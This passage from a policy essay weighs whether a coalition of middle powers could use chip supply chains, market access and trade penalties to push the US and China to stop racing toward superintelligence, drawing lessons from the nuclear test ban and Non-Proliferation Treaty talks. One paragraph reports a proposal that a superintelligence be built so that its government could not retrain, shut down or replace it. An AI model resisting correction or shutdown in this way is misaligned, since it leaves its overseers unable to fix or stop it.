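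According to the proposal, the superpowers would stop racing and join the coalition once either could severely weaken the other by joining. If most other large economies were already members, whichever superpower joined first would leave the other almost isolated, so neither would want to be the last one outside.

The most difficult period would come just after the first superpower joined, because it would have to stop its own frontier development while its rival continued, at least until isolation began to hurt the rival. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company could catch up with a paused United States in around six months, which gives a rough idea of the time available. An embargo on new chips would do little in that time, because AI chips usually last a few years. The first superpower to join would need faster measures, or good reason to think that its rival would soon follow.

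### How close the September signatories come

The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI gives a rough idea of who might join such a coalition, although its signatories did not commit themselves to trade penalties. On approximate 2024 figures, the twenty countries whose leaders appear on the list published by the President of the Republic of Finland produce about $16.8 trillion of the world's $111 trillion GDP at market exchange rates. They have about 490 million of its 8.1 billion people. (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.)

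| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| The twenty signatories | 15% | 6% |
| Adding the other 19 EU members | 24% | 9% |
| Adding India | 19% | 24% |
| Adding India and Brazil | 21% | 26% |
| Adding India and Japan | 22% | 25% |
| Adding Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh | 19% | 20% |

The population test is harder to meet. The European Commission signed the call, but its signature does not commit the 19 EU members that did not sign. Even if all 19 joined, the group would have less than a tenth of the world's people.

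India is close to indispensable. With India, the group would easily pass the population threshold and need only one more large economy, such as Brazil, Japan or Britain, to pass both. Without India, it could add the five most populous countries left after the United States and China and still fall just short on GDP. It would need a sixth large country, such as Mexico, to meet the GDP threshold. Exchange rates could change results this close to 20%, but India would still be as important.

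The thresholds also don't account for who makes chips. The twenty signatories, together with India and Brazil, would meet both thresholds without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. The agreement could then take effect with the Netherlands as the coalition's only major supplier of chipmaking equipment, and the coalition would have much less power over AI development than its share of world GDP suggests. Adding a third threshold, based on control of the chip supply chain, would fit the proposal's purpose better.

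### What the smaller states could withhold

The estimates below are rough judgements. Nobody has yet withheld most of these things from the United States, so the replacement times mainly reflect how hard each one is to build. For comparison, Scher and colleagues think that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure.

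| Leverage | Whom it hurts | Time to replace | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | Both: the US through its chip suppliers, China through older machines and repairs | Perhaps a decade for the most advanced | US ban on parts; Chinese limits on minerals |
| Taiwanese chipmaking | Mainly the US | Several years | Weaker US military support |
| Korean memory | Both, but the US more | A few years, with Micron as a partial substitute | US pressure on the alliance; Chinese pressure on Korean factories in China |
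| Japanese materials and equipment | Both | From months to several years, depending on the item | US tariffs; Chinese limits on minerals |
| Market access | The US for AI services, China for manufactured goods | Several years to find comparable customers | Tariffs; loss of access to AI models |
| Sites for data centres | Mainly the US | One to three years | Limits on chip sales to the host |
| Votes | Neither directly | Not applicable | Usually little |
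| Mediation | Neither; its withdrawal would make talks harder | Quickly, if the superpowers talk directly | Little while both want it |

A single missing input can stop chip production even when everything else is available. Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and sometimes up to 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Japanese companies are major suppliers of silicon wafers and of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use to print circuits. Photoresists are a less famous source of leverage than ASML machines, but factories use them up continually, so a cut-off would affect production sooner.

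The same dependence gives the superpowers ways to respond. ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, where the American government could stop their export. China also has leverage. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch network of China specialists, describes how export controls have grown from a specialised arms-control measure into a general tool of great-power competition, in which China plays a central role.

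A chip embargo would put most of its pressure on the United States, even if its terms were the same for both countries. The United States has far more AI computing power than China and depends more on new deliveries from Taiwan and South Korea. American controls have already restricted China's access to the best chips, and ASML has never delivered its most advanced machines to China. Such a one-sided penalty can leave the United States worse off while China keeps racing.

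To avoid that, the coalition would have to put some pressure on China too, though it could be milder. The Netherlands and Japan could withhold the older machines, spare parts and materials that Chinese chipmakers still buy, and the European Union could restrict Chinese goods' access to its market.

China's experience under the American controls is the best available guide to how a superpower might respond to an embargo. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised costs and made powerful hardware harder to obtain. Chinese companies adapted with permitted chips, better software and models that need less computing power. They stayed close behind the American leaders, and in March 2026 the gap between the best models was small. The controls probably slowed China but did not persuade it to stop developing AI.

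An embargo would also take time to have an effect because better methods get more from the same chips. If efficiency continued to triple each year, a fixed stock of chips could in two years do the work of nine times as many today. MIRI's draft restricts research for this reason, but a middle-power coalition could not enforce such a rule inside the United States or China. Withholding chips could delay a determined superpower and make racing more expensive, but it probably could not stop one on its own.

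Taiwan may have the most leverage and the least freedom to use it, because it depends on American support against China and neither superpower recognises it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow an AI agreement without formally joining, just as it already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. That would suit a deal that both superpowers supported, but it would not protect Taiwan if it joined an embargo against the United States.

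Import restrictions would hurt American companies that sell AI services abroad, but the members' own businesses would lose those services. The coalition's controls also wouldn't easily reach models that anyone can download, which include many of China's leading models. SIPRI notes that existing export controls generally exempt software in the public domain, so members would have to write new rules for such models and enforce them against copies already in circulation.

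Data centres may be more useful for maintaining an agreement than for forcing countries into one. A company that is refused a site in one country can look for another, but once it has built a data centre, the host country has some power over expensive equipment. Scher and colleagues mention that important AI infrastructure could be moved to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. A superpower might accept this as a guarantee if it had decided to cooperate, but it would keep its best chips at home if it still meant to race.

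Voting is easy and can put a subject on the agenda, but it doesn't cut off anyone's supply of chips. The Netherlands and South Korea have led international consultations on military AI that produced declarations in favour of human control. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* calls such efforts "mostly disjointed and reactive", because the great powers and large companies want to exploit the technology for their own advantage.

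Mediation could do more if the superpowers wanted an agreement but did not trust each other. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) notes that even developers cannot fully explain how their models work. Governments therefore have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, which gives influence to whoever runs a credible inspection system. Tran argues that South Korea, Singapore, India and other states with technical skill and ties to both superpowers could certify systems and translate between rival sets of rules.

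Tran's intermediaries gain influence partly by delaying commitments and cooperating selectively with each side. This fits poorly with an embargo, because the middle-power coalition needs members that commit early and impose penalties automatically. India's role would be especially awkward. The coalition could hardly reach its population threshold without India, but India might gain more as a go-between.

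### Picking off members one by one

A critic of the middle-power proposal pointed out that even if members agreed to share the losses from retaliation, the United States could still press them separately. It could threaten one with tariffs and another with the loss of military aid, while offering a third privileged access to AI. Estonia depends on NATO for its defence against Russia, and Bahrain hosts an American naval headquarters, so the United States could put pressure on either without mentioning AI.

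A few departures could matter a lot. The twenty signatories with India and Brazil would have just under 21% of world GDP, and their share would fall to 19% if Spain left. If India left, their share of world population would fall to about 9%. A treaty would have to specify whether its penalties lapse when membership drops below the threshold. If they do, a superpower would know which members it had to win over.

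One of the proposal's drafters accepted the objection and said the team had not had time to address it in the first version. The drafter suggested very heavy penalties for members that defected, and argued that the coalition would need governments that took the danger of superintelligence very seriously. Leaders who expected even the best outcome of the race to end their country's independence would be hard to tempt with a trade deal.

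Penalties for leaving could work, as the bargaining models suggest, but the remaining members would have to impose them while under pressure themselves. Deep conviction would help more, but it might not survive an election, and it varies between countries. A government that feared Russia or a recession more than superintelligence could sign sincerely and still leave when Washington made it choose.

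The same drafter would be surprised if members organised quickly enough to avoid using any of the penalties. If a superpower already believed that superintelligence was near, the harshest economic measures might only slow it down while the middle powers prepared a military deterrent. That plan is much more dangerous than an embargo that gets everyone to negotiate, and it would probably scare off some of the governments needed to reach the thresholds.

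### Trading support for guarantees

Forethought, an organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI, gives middle powers almost the opposite advice. It thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence, which could leave the United States with nearly all the world's economic output. But it considers the contest with China uncertain enough that Washington needs allies. It therefore advises middle powers to supply chips, along with diplomatic and military support, and to demand continued access to frontier AI in return. They would seek the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

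Forethought suggests ways to deter a later refusal. Middle powers could host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, invest heavily in the leading companies and use AI so widely that the companies would lose a great deal by cutting them off. They would also need a credible alternative, and Forethought thinks only China could be one. If the United States withheld its models, its allies should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought acknowledges that this is far outside current political debate.

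In Forethought's optimistic case, access to AI might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. AI needs factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands to produce much of its value, and most of these are outside the United States. If competition kept prices low enough that AI companies didn't capture most of the value, the owners of those assets could keep a large share of it.

A promise of access could also lose its value once the United States no longer needed allied chips. To guard against this, Forethought suggests that allies demand kill switches in American data centres, so that they could destroy the equipment if Washington broke its word. They would also ask for any superintelligence to be designed to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. This would be reliable only if the American government could not retrain the system, turn it off or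 replace it. Forethought concedes that many Americans might think this insane, and that it would be very hard to verify.

The plan is a version of the Vassal's Wager with added guarantees, meant to improve the last of the four chances, that the winner treats its allies well. If the guarantees raised that chance from 70% to 95% in the earlier illustration, the wager would succeed about 36% of the time instead of 27%. Allied support might also make an American victory more likely, but by itself it would do little to prevent a loss of control or a war with China. One drawback Forethought lists is that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner.

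It is easier for a single government to start the bargain than to form a coalition. The Netherlands could negotiate over lithography without waiting for India, and Washington would have less reason to punish a supplier that offered help. But each separate bargain would make a coalition harder to form. The Netherlands cannot promise ASML's machines to the United States in return for access to AI and also threaten to withhold them unless the United States stops racing. Forethought still proposes that middle powers demand a pause if they see the United States heading for total dominance, though it thinks Washington might refuse. By then, the middle powers would already have supplied many of the chips.

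## Nuclear test bans: long pressure, then a deal among a few

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear test explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid them everywhere, but it has never entered into force. Smaller states campaigned for both. Before 1963 they had votes and arguments but, unlike today's makers of AI chips, nothing that the superpowers needed. In 1995 they briefly had something the nuclear powers wanted, which makes the two treaties useful to compare.

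### From Bravo to the first moratorium

On 1 March 1954, local time, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Bravo. The yield was 15 megatons, nearly twice what the testers expected, and dangerous fallout covered about 5,000 square miles. The fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to one crewman's death, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history based on declassified American documents.

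A month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on test explosions, which could begin before anyone settled the harder questions of production and stockpiles. He also wanted the nuclear powers to publish what they knew about the weapons' effects, and asked states without nuclear weapons to speak out too. The House of the People's *Parliamentary Debates* (1954) record his view that informed world opinion was "the most effective factor" in getting results.

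President Dwight Eisenhower's administration briefly considered a halt to nuclear testing. In May 1954 Eisenhower told his National Security Council that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot", and complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them. From 1953 to 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric tests.

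At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union put pressure on the United States to act by announcing that it would unilaterally stop nuclear testing. A few weeks later the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked a group of advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". He was afraid of losing allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain, and did not mention India or the other neutral states.

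Scientists dealt with the practical objections. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told the White House that the United States would be ahead in nearly every class of weapon by the end of the year, and that inspectors and monitoring stations could detect most cheating. That summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They finished their report on 21 August, and the next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.

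In *Looking Back*, Wittner calls public concern a key factor behind the moratorium. Groups such as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957, had helped to spread that concern. The American documents support this, but in them the scientists play an equally large part. Protest gave Eisenhower a reason to stop testing, and with the Geneva report he could do so without having to trust Moscow.

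The three governments then spent more than three years negotiating over inspections. At one stage the Americans and British wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. Part of the quarrel came from a mistake by American Air Force analysts, who had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes that looked like explosions. Their work was so secret that nobody discovered the error for several years.

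The UN General Assembly voted in December 1960 to urge the three powers to continue the testing moratorium. By August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President John F. Kennedy wanted to resume testing but told his advisers that "the UN problem is a serious one". He put off announcing the decision and asked his ambassador in Delhi to win Nehru over. This delay is the best archival evidence that the opinion of smaller states altered a superpower's timetable.

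World opinion changed only the American timetable for testing. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would test again, and by 5 September it had exploded three weapons. Kennedy then ordered underground tests, which began ten days later. In October, United Nations records show, 87 states voted to ask the Soviet Union not to explode a 50-megaton bomb, but it exploded the bomb anyway. World opinion had worked like the one-sided penalty in the bargaining models, restraining the government that cared more about its reputation while the other prepared to test.

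### The eight in Geneva

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament opened in Geneva in March 1962. It had five seats for each bloc and eight for non-aligned states, which belonged to neither: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France did not take its seat. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept the test ban talks in a subcommittee of their own.

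On 16 April the eight proposed a way around the dispute over inspections. Existing national observation posts would send their data to an international commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries. If the commission could not explain a suspicious event, the government concerned would have to help it find out more, and "could invite" it to visit the site. The eight did not make clear whether a government could refuse a visit, although the superpowers disagreed on exactly this point.

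Both sides welcomed the plan, at least in public. The Soviet Union accepted it within three days as a basis for negotiation, and the United States and Britain accepted it as "one of the bases", according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Communication dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (1962). But the Soviet Union took the words "could invite" to mean that inspections were voluntary, while the United States took the promise of full cooperation to mean that they were compulsory.

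In private the Americans were less interested. Kennedy approved a new series of atmospheric tests two days after the eight presented their plan. In May the American delegation reported home that it had "carefully hedged" everything it said about the plan, while "creating impression that we too are seriously exploring its potentialities". The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* also shows that the delegation had turned the discussion into a quarrel with Moscow over what the plan meant, which discouraged the eight from explaining it themselves.

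The plan was of some use. On 9 May the Soviet representative said that Moscow might in some cases invite the proposed commission to inspect a site. United Nations records show that in a debate later that year, one speaker credited the eight with making the nuclear powers more flexible, and another thought their plan had "unfrozen the situation", though not quite as they intended. But diplomats have reason to praise such efforts in public, so the confidential telegram is better evidence of the plan's effect on American policy. It recommended only that any new American move be "at least superficially" related to the plan.

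The General Assembly tried again in November 1962, calling for all tests to stop by 1 January 1963. If the nuclear powers could not agree on a full treaty by then, the resolution said they should immediately ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and suspend underground tests in the meantime. It passed by 75 votes to none, with 21 abstentions. But in separate votes on its paragraphs, the United States and Britain opposed the deadline and the Soviet bloc opposed the fallback, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the debate.

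### From Cuba to Moscow

Eisenhower proposed a partial ban, limited to the atmosphere, in April 1959. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did the same in September 1961, and in August 1962 they presented a complete draft covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. Other countries can detect tests in those places from a distance, so the draft did not require inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected all three offers. The treaty therefore came in 1963 mainly because Khrushchev changed his mind.

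The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener on a treaty, but it didn't settle what kind. In the letters that ended the crisis, both wrote of the need for progress on arms control. In December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, because he believed an American negotiator had already suggested two to four. The Americans asked for eight to ten, although Kennedy had privately authorised them to settle for five. Khrushchev felt cheated, and the talks stalled again.

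Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE, helped restart the test-ban talks. Kennedy used him as an unofficial messenger to Khrushchev in December 1962 and April 1963. On the second trip, Cousins persuaded Khrushchev that the dispute over the number of inspections was an honest misunderstanding. He then urged Kennedy to give a major speech on peace and supplied a draft. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, announcing talks in Moscow and a halt to American atmospheric tests. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

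Wittner is a sympathetic historian of the peace movement, but Kennedy's officials confirm much of this account. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the April meeting "helped to make history". Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, said the State Department would never have proposed such a speech. Still, Cousins mattered because both leaders were willing to listen to him, and the same errand might have achieved nothing months earlier or later.

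The Moscow talks began on 15 July, took ten days and included no non-aligned state. Khrushchev ruled out all inspections, even the two or three he had offered, so the negotiators took up the Anglo-American draft of August 1962. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviet Union accepted a right to withdraw, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to the official American record.

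Kennedy needed the Senate's consent, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have ruined his chances of getting it by opposing the treaty. They supported it on condition that the United States continued underground testing and improved its ability to monitor other countries. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. It entered into force on 10 October, about two months after the three governments signed it, and the Pentagon was already preparing larger underground tests.

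### What the non-aligned states changed

There is a strong case that the non-aligned states helped put a test ban on the agenda. Nehru proposed a standstill before either superpower did, and their votes kept the subject under discussion when negotiations stalled. They did not do this alone, since fallout would have alarmed the public anyway and the Soviet Union was campaigning for a ban by the mid-1950s.

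The smaller countries' effect on the timing of the deal is much harder to find. They pressed for a ban in much the same way from 1954 to 1963, so their pressure does not explain why Khrushchev suddenly accepted a partial ban four years after the Western powers had offered one. The missile crisis, the two leaders' private contacts and Kennedy's speech all came much closer to the decision.

Kennedy also hoped that a treaty would slow China's nuclear programme, and Khrushchev was competing with Beijing for leadership of the communist world. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks records that the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted as many signatures as possible so that China would stand alone on a subject that was "highly emotional" for poorer countries. If so, the opinion of smaller states did influence the treaty's timing, because Khrushchev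 could use it against China. Harriman called his account of Khrushchev's motives a theory he was "beginning to piece together", and Soviet records would test it better.

The eight largely failed to shape the treaty's terms. They wanted an international scientific commission and an end to all tests, underground as well as atmospheric. The treaty created no commission, and the superpowers gave up only the tests that spread fallout widely and that other countries could detect without inspectors. Public fear and ease of detection probably determined which tests were banned, though it is difficult to say which factor mattered more.

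More than a hundred states eventually signed the treaty, but France and China kept testing, although American arms control officials had expected a ban to put pressure on them to stop early. China exploded its first nuclear weapon in October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. France held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific before it moved its testing underground. Support from the superpowers and most of the world did not stop two governments that were determined to catch up, and an AI agreement that relies on example to restrain the next developers could fail in the same way.

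### A bargain in 1995 and a veto in 1996

Smaller states had more leverage three decades later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them, had an initial term of 25 years. When that term ended in 1995, its members had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. The nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension, and the other members agreed to one as part of a package that included finishing a comprehensive test ban "no later than 1996".

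Smaller states seem to have traded something of value here for a superpower concession. The bargain probably did not start the negotiations, but it gave them a deadline that the nuclear powers would have found embarrassing to miss. The Soviet Union had already held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and negotiations had opened in Geneva in January 1994. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, dates serious progress from the extension.

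The deal was flawed because the non-nuclear states gave a permanent extension in return for a promise to finish negotiating, and nobody promised to ratify the result. When ratification later failed, the non-nuclear states had nothing left to withhold. Middle powers that trade chips for access to AI could avoid this by giving their support in stages, each depending on what the other side had already done.

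Countries negotiated the comprehensive ban in the Conference on Disarmament, a successor to the eighteen-nation committee. Any member of the Conference can block a decision. China and France strained the talks by insisting on a few last tests of their own. In August 1996 India, which had been the first country to propose a standstill, blocked the text. It objected that the nuclear powers had set no timetable for giving up their weapons and could go on improving them without explosions.

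Australia got round the veto by taking the same text to the General Assembly, which needs only a majority. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to three, with India, Bhutan and Libya voting against and five countries abstaining. Australia's move shows what a middle power can do with diplomacy alone, but it worked because the nuclear powers had already accepted the text, so Australia did not have to change their minds.

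### Forty-four ratifications

The Assembly could not remove a second set of vetoes, because negotiators had written them into the treaty. The treaty enters into force only when all 44 named states have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, according to International Atomic Energy Agency lists. Britain, China and Russia insisted on including India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India regarded the clause as an attempt to force it to join, which hardened its opposition.

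Every other country on the list had the same power under the clause. In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority to pass. Critics argued that nobody could verify the ban reliably, and unlike the 1963 treaty, it left the weapons laboratories no tests at all. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000. In November 2023 it withdrew its ratification, saying that it was matching the American position, but it remains a signatory.

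Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (September 2026) put the number of ratifications at 179. Yet nine holdouts were enough to keep the treaty from taking effect.

| Holdout | Position on the treaty | Last declared test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed; Senate rejected it in 1999 | 1992 |
| Russia | Signed; withdrew its ratification in 2023 | 1990 (as the Soviet Union) |
| China | Signed but not ratified | 1996 |
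| India | Not signed | 1998 |
| Pakistan | Not signed | 1998 |
| North Korea | Not signed | 2017 |
| Israel | Signed but not ratified | None |
| Egypt | Signed but not ratified | None |
| Iran | Signed but not ratified | None |

The clause is demanding. If each of the 44 states had a 99% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify would be only 64%. At 95% each, it would be about 10%. A treaty that named just two states would have the same 64% chance if each were only 80% likely to ratify. In practice, the states' decisions affect one another, which can make full ratification even less likely. China has little reason to ratify before the United States, or India before China, so one refusal can delay several others.

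The 1963 treaty needed only three ratifications to take effect, all from governments that had just negotiated it. An AI treaty that required ratification only by the United States and China would be closer to that model. Requiring ratification by every country with a large data centre would give many governments a veto over an agreement that could work without them.

### Restraint without a treaty in force

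Apart from North Korea, no country has openly exploded a nuclear weapon since 1998. The voluntary halts that the large nuclear powers began in the 1990s have lasted far longer than the first moratorium, which collapsed in less than three years. The end of the Cold War and better detection both helped. By 2003 monitors were very likely to notice any test above one kiloton, according to Burr and Montford. The unratified treaty has also helped, because its signatories must not defeat its purpose and its preparatory organisation already runs a worldwide network of sensors.

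That restraint is now less secure. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and Trump accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which they deny, according to the Associated Press report *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). Russian officials blame Washington for the treaty's failure to take effect. By mid-November 2026 none of the three countries had announced a new nuclear explosion. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's preparatory organisation, was still warning that resumed testing could set off a "domino effect", according to Sputnik's *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织：恢复核试验可能引发“多米诺骨牌效应* (2026).

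The accusation against China revives an argument from 1959. American scientists warned then that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, so that weaker shock waves would reach distant sensors. A 10-kiloton test would have needed a cavity of about a million cubic metres, and some officials doubted that anyone could dig one. In 2026 the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise such a test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

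If the treaty were in force, a member could ask for an inspection of a suspected Chinese test site. Until then, sensors can pick up a suspicious signal, but nobody has the right to inspect the site. A voluntary pause on frontier AI would have the same weakness, which would probably matter sooner because a secret training run produces no shock wave for other countries to detect.

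## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a superpower draft that others changed

In 1995 the non-nuclear states could demand a test ban because the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed renewing. The superpowers had wanted it to last permanently. They settled its central rules in private, but by the time it opened for signature in 1968, other governments had won a 25-year term, a duty to negotiate on disarmament and several smaller changes.

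The treaty defines nuclear powers as the countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They must not pass their weapons on, and the other members accept inspections of their civilian nuclear industry.

### Ireland's resolutions

Ireland had no nuclear weapons and belonged to neither bloc. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN General Assembly every year from 1958 to 1961. In 1960 Ghana, Japan, Mexico and Morocco co-sponsored a resolution that urged all governments to seek a permanent agreement and to hold back voluntarily in the meantime. It passed by 68 votes to none, with 26 abstentions, including Australia, Belgium and Brazil (UN General Assembly, *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons*, 1960).

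The first draft of Ireland's 1961 resolution asked only the nuclear powers to conclude an agreement, as the Irish diplomat Seán Ronan (1961) reported in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. The final text called on all states to negotiate one. Nuclear states would promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or the knowledge to make them, and other states would promise not to make or acquire such weapons. The Irish delegation sidestepped French objections by having the Assembly adopt the resolution by acclamation on 4 December, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

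Those two promises became the first two articles of the treaty, so Ireland has a strong claim to have put the subject on the agenda. It had much less effect on when the deal was reached. The resolution did not settle whether a nuclear force shared among allies would count as handing over weapons, and the superpowers argued about that until the end of 1966.

### The quarrel over NATO

The United States had been considering a multilateral force, in which NATO members would own nuclear weapons jointly. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty mainly to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons. The American draft of August 1965 left room for a shared force, but the Soviet draft of September ruled one out.

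In November 1965 the General Assembly adopted five principles that the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee had proposed for a treaty. The treaty should have no loopholes, contain "an acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states, lead towards disarmament, work in practice and leave regions free to ban nuclear weapons altogether. The principles gave non-nuclear governments an agreed standard for judging the superpowers' drafts, though they did nothing to end the quarrel over NATO.

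American and Soviet diplomats ended the quarrel themselves in the autumn of 1966, mostly in the American negotiator William Foster's room at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York. Roland Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet team, describes in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) how they tried several formulas before agreeing to forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". This ruled out a multilateral force without mentioning it, which spared the United States some embarrassment with the Germans. In turn, the Soviet Union did not challenge NATO's consultations on nuclear planning or the American weapons kept under American control on allied territory.

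The negotiators had agreed on the first two articles by early December 1966, and the wording stayed the same to the end. No non-aligned state took part. Timerbaev mainly credits a growing belief in Washington that the spread of nuclear weapons threatened American security. Moscow was worried too, and its foreign ministry listed ten countries that might soon start making nuclear weapons. A change of government in Bonn also helped, because the new foreign minister, Willy Brandt, told the Americans that West Germany did not want such weapons.

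Smaller states had a much clearer effect on timing the following year, when they slowed the treaty down. West Germany and its five partners in Euratom, the European atomic energy community, wanted to keep their own inspectors. The Soviet Union objected that this would let allies inspect one another and insisted on inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The dispute took more than a year to resolve, and President Lyndon Johnson eventually wrote to the West German chancellor to urge him to accept.

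### From eight articles to eleven

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union gave the Geneva committee identical drafts, submitted separately because the Soviet Union was not yet ready to put its name to a joint text. Both left the inspection article blank. The committee worked by consensus, and the chief Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, told the Americans that the committee could not endorse the treaty unless every member agreed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. Even small members therefore had some bargaining power.

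The superpowers presented a complete draft on 18 January 1968, revised it on 11 March and accepted a few last changes at the General Assembly in May. The table compares the August draft with the final treaty.

| Subject (final article) | August 1967 draft | Final text | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer and acquisition of weapons (I, II) | Forbidden | Same | Nobody succeeded in changing it |
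| Inspection (III) | Blank | IAEA inspection of non-nuclear states, which may sign agreements with it singly or as a group | Euratom members, for the group option |
| Peaceful nuclear energy (IV) | A right to develop it and exchange information | Adds equipment and materials, and a duty to help others | Mexico, Nigeria, Brazil, Romania |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions (V) | A statement in the preamble | A binding article offering cheap access | Mexico |
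| Disarmament (VI) | Statements in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith | United Arab Republic, Mexico, Sweden |
| Regional bans (VII) | A statement in the preamble | A separate article | Mexico |
| Amendments (VIII) | Could bind members that had not ratified them | Bind only members that ratify them | Romania |
| Reviews (VIII) | One conference after five years | Further conferences at five-year intervals if a majority wants them | Sweden |
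| Entry into force (IX) | Number of states blank | The United States, Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | Mexico wanted 60 others |
| Duration (X) | Unlimited | 25 years, then a vote on how long to extend it | Italy, West Germany, Switzerland |

Mexico brought about more of these changes than any other country. Its representative, Jorge Castañeda, argued that states that gave up their own nuclear experiments should have a legal right to the scientific benefits of other countries' work. The superpowers accepted part of this in January and more of it in May. Glenn Seaborg of the US Atomic Energy Commission thought the ransom for non-nuclear states' signatures was getting somewhat out of control.

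The disarmament article developed in stages. In March 1966 the United Arab Republic asked for a legal duty to end the arms race and to reduce and eliminate nuclear weapons, and in August the eight non-aligned states jointly called for concrete steps. The August 1967 draft contained only a declaration of intent in the preamble. The U.S. State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* credited that wording to the eight, although they had wanted more. Mexico then proposed an article that listed specific measures, such as destroying all existing stocks of nuclear weapons. The superpowers based their article on Mexico's text but removed the list. In February 1968 Sweden asked them to specify that talks on ending the nuclear arms race should produce results "at an early date" and that disarmament included nuclear disarmament. The March draft included both changes, and its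 preamble added a Swedish reference to ending all nuclear tests.

The American draft of 1965 already allowed for a review conference because governments that wanted the treaty to lead to disarmament had asked for one. The Soviet government feared that members would use such meetings to weaken the treaty's basic obligations, and in December 1967 it told its delegation to oppose holding one every five years. Sweden's compromise let a majority of members call a conference. Britain, with Italian support, had the conferences also examine the aims in the preamble, because those aims covered disarmament more fully than the new article did.

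Timerbaev's account of the treaty's duration is inconsistent, at least in its English translation. It calls the 25-year clause an "uneasy compromise" with non-nuclear governments but also says Italy's proposals had no influence on it. The dates suggest the proposals did have an influence. Both superpowers had insisted since 1965 on a treaty with no end date, and they gave way less than three months after Italy proposed a fixed term in October 1967. Brandt had asked for a five-year renewal period that month, and Switzerland wanted a fixed term so that the nuclear powers would have a deadline for limiting their own weapons.

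### What the superpowers refused

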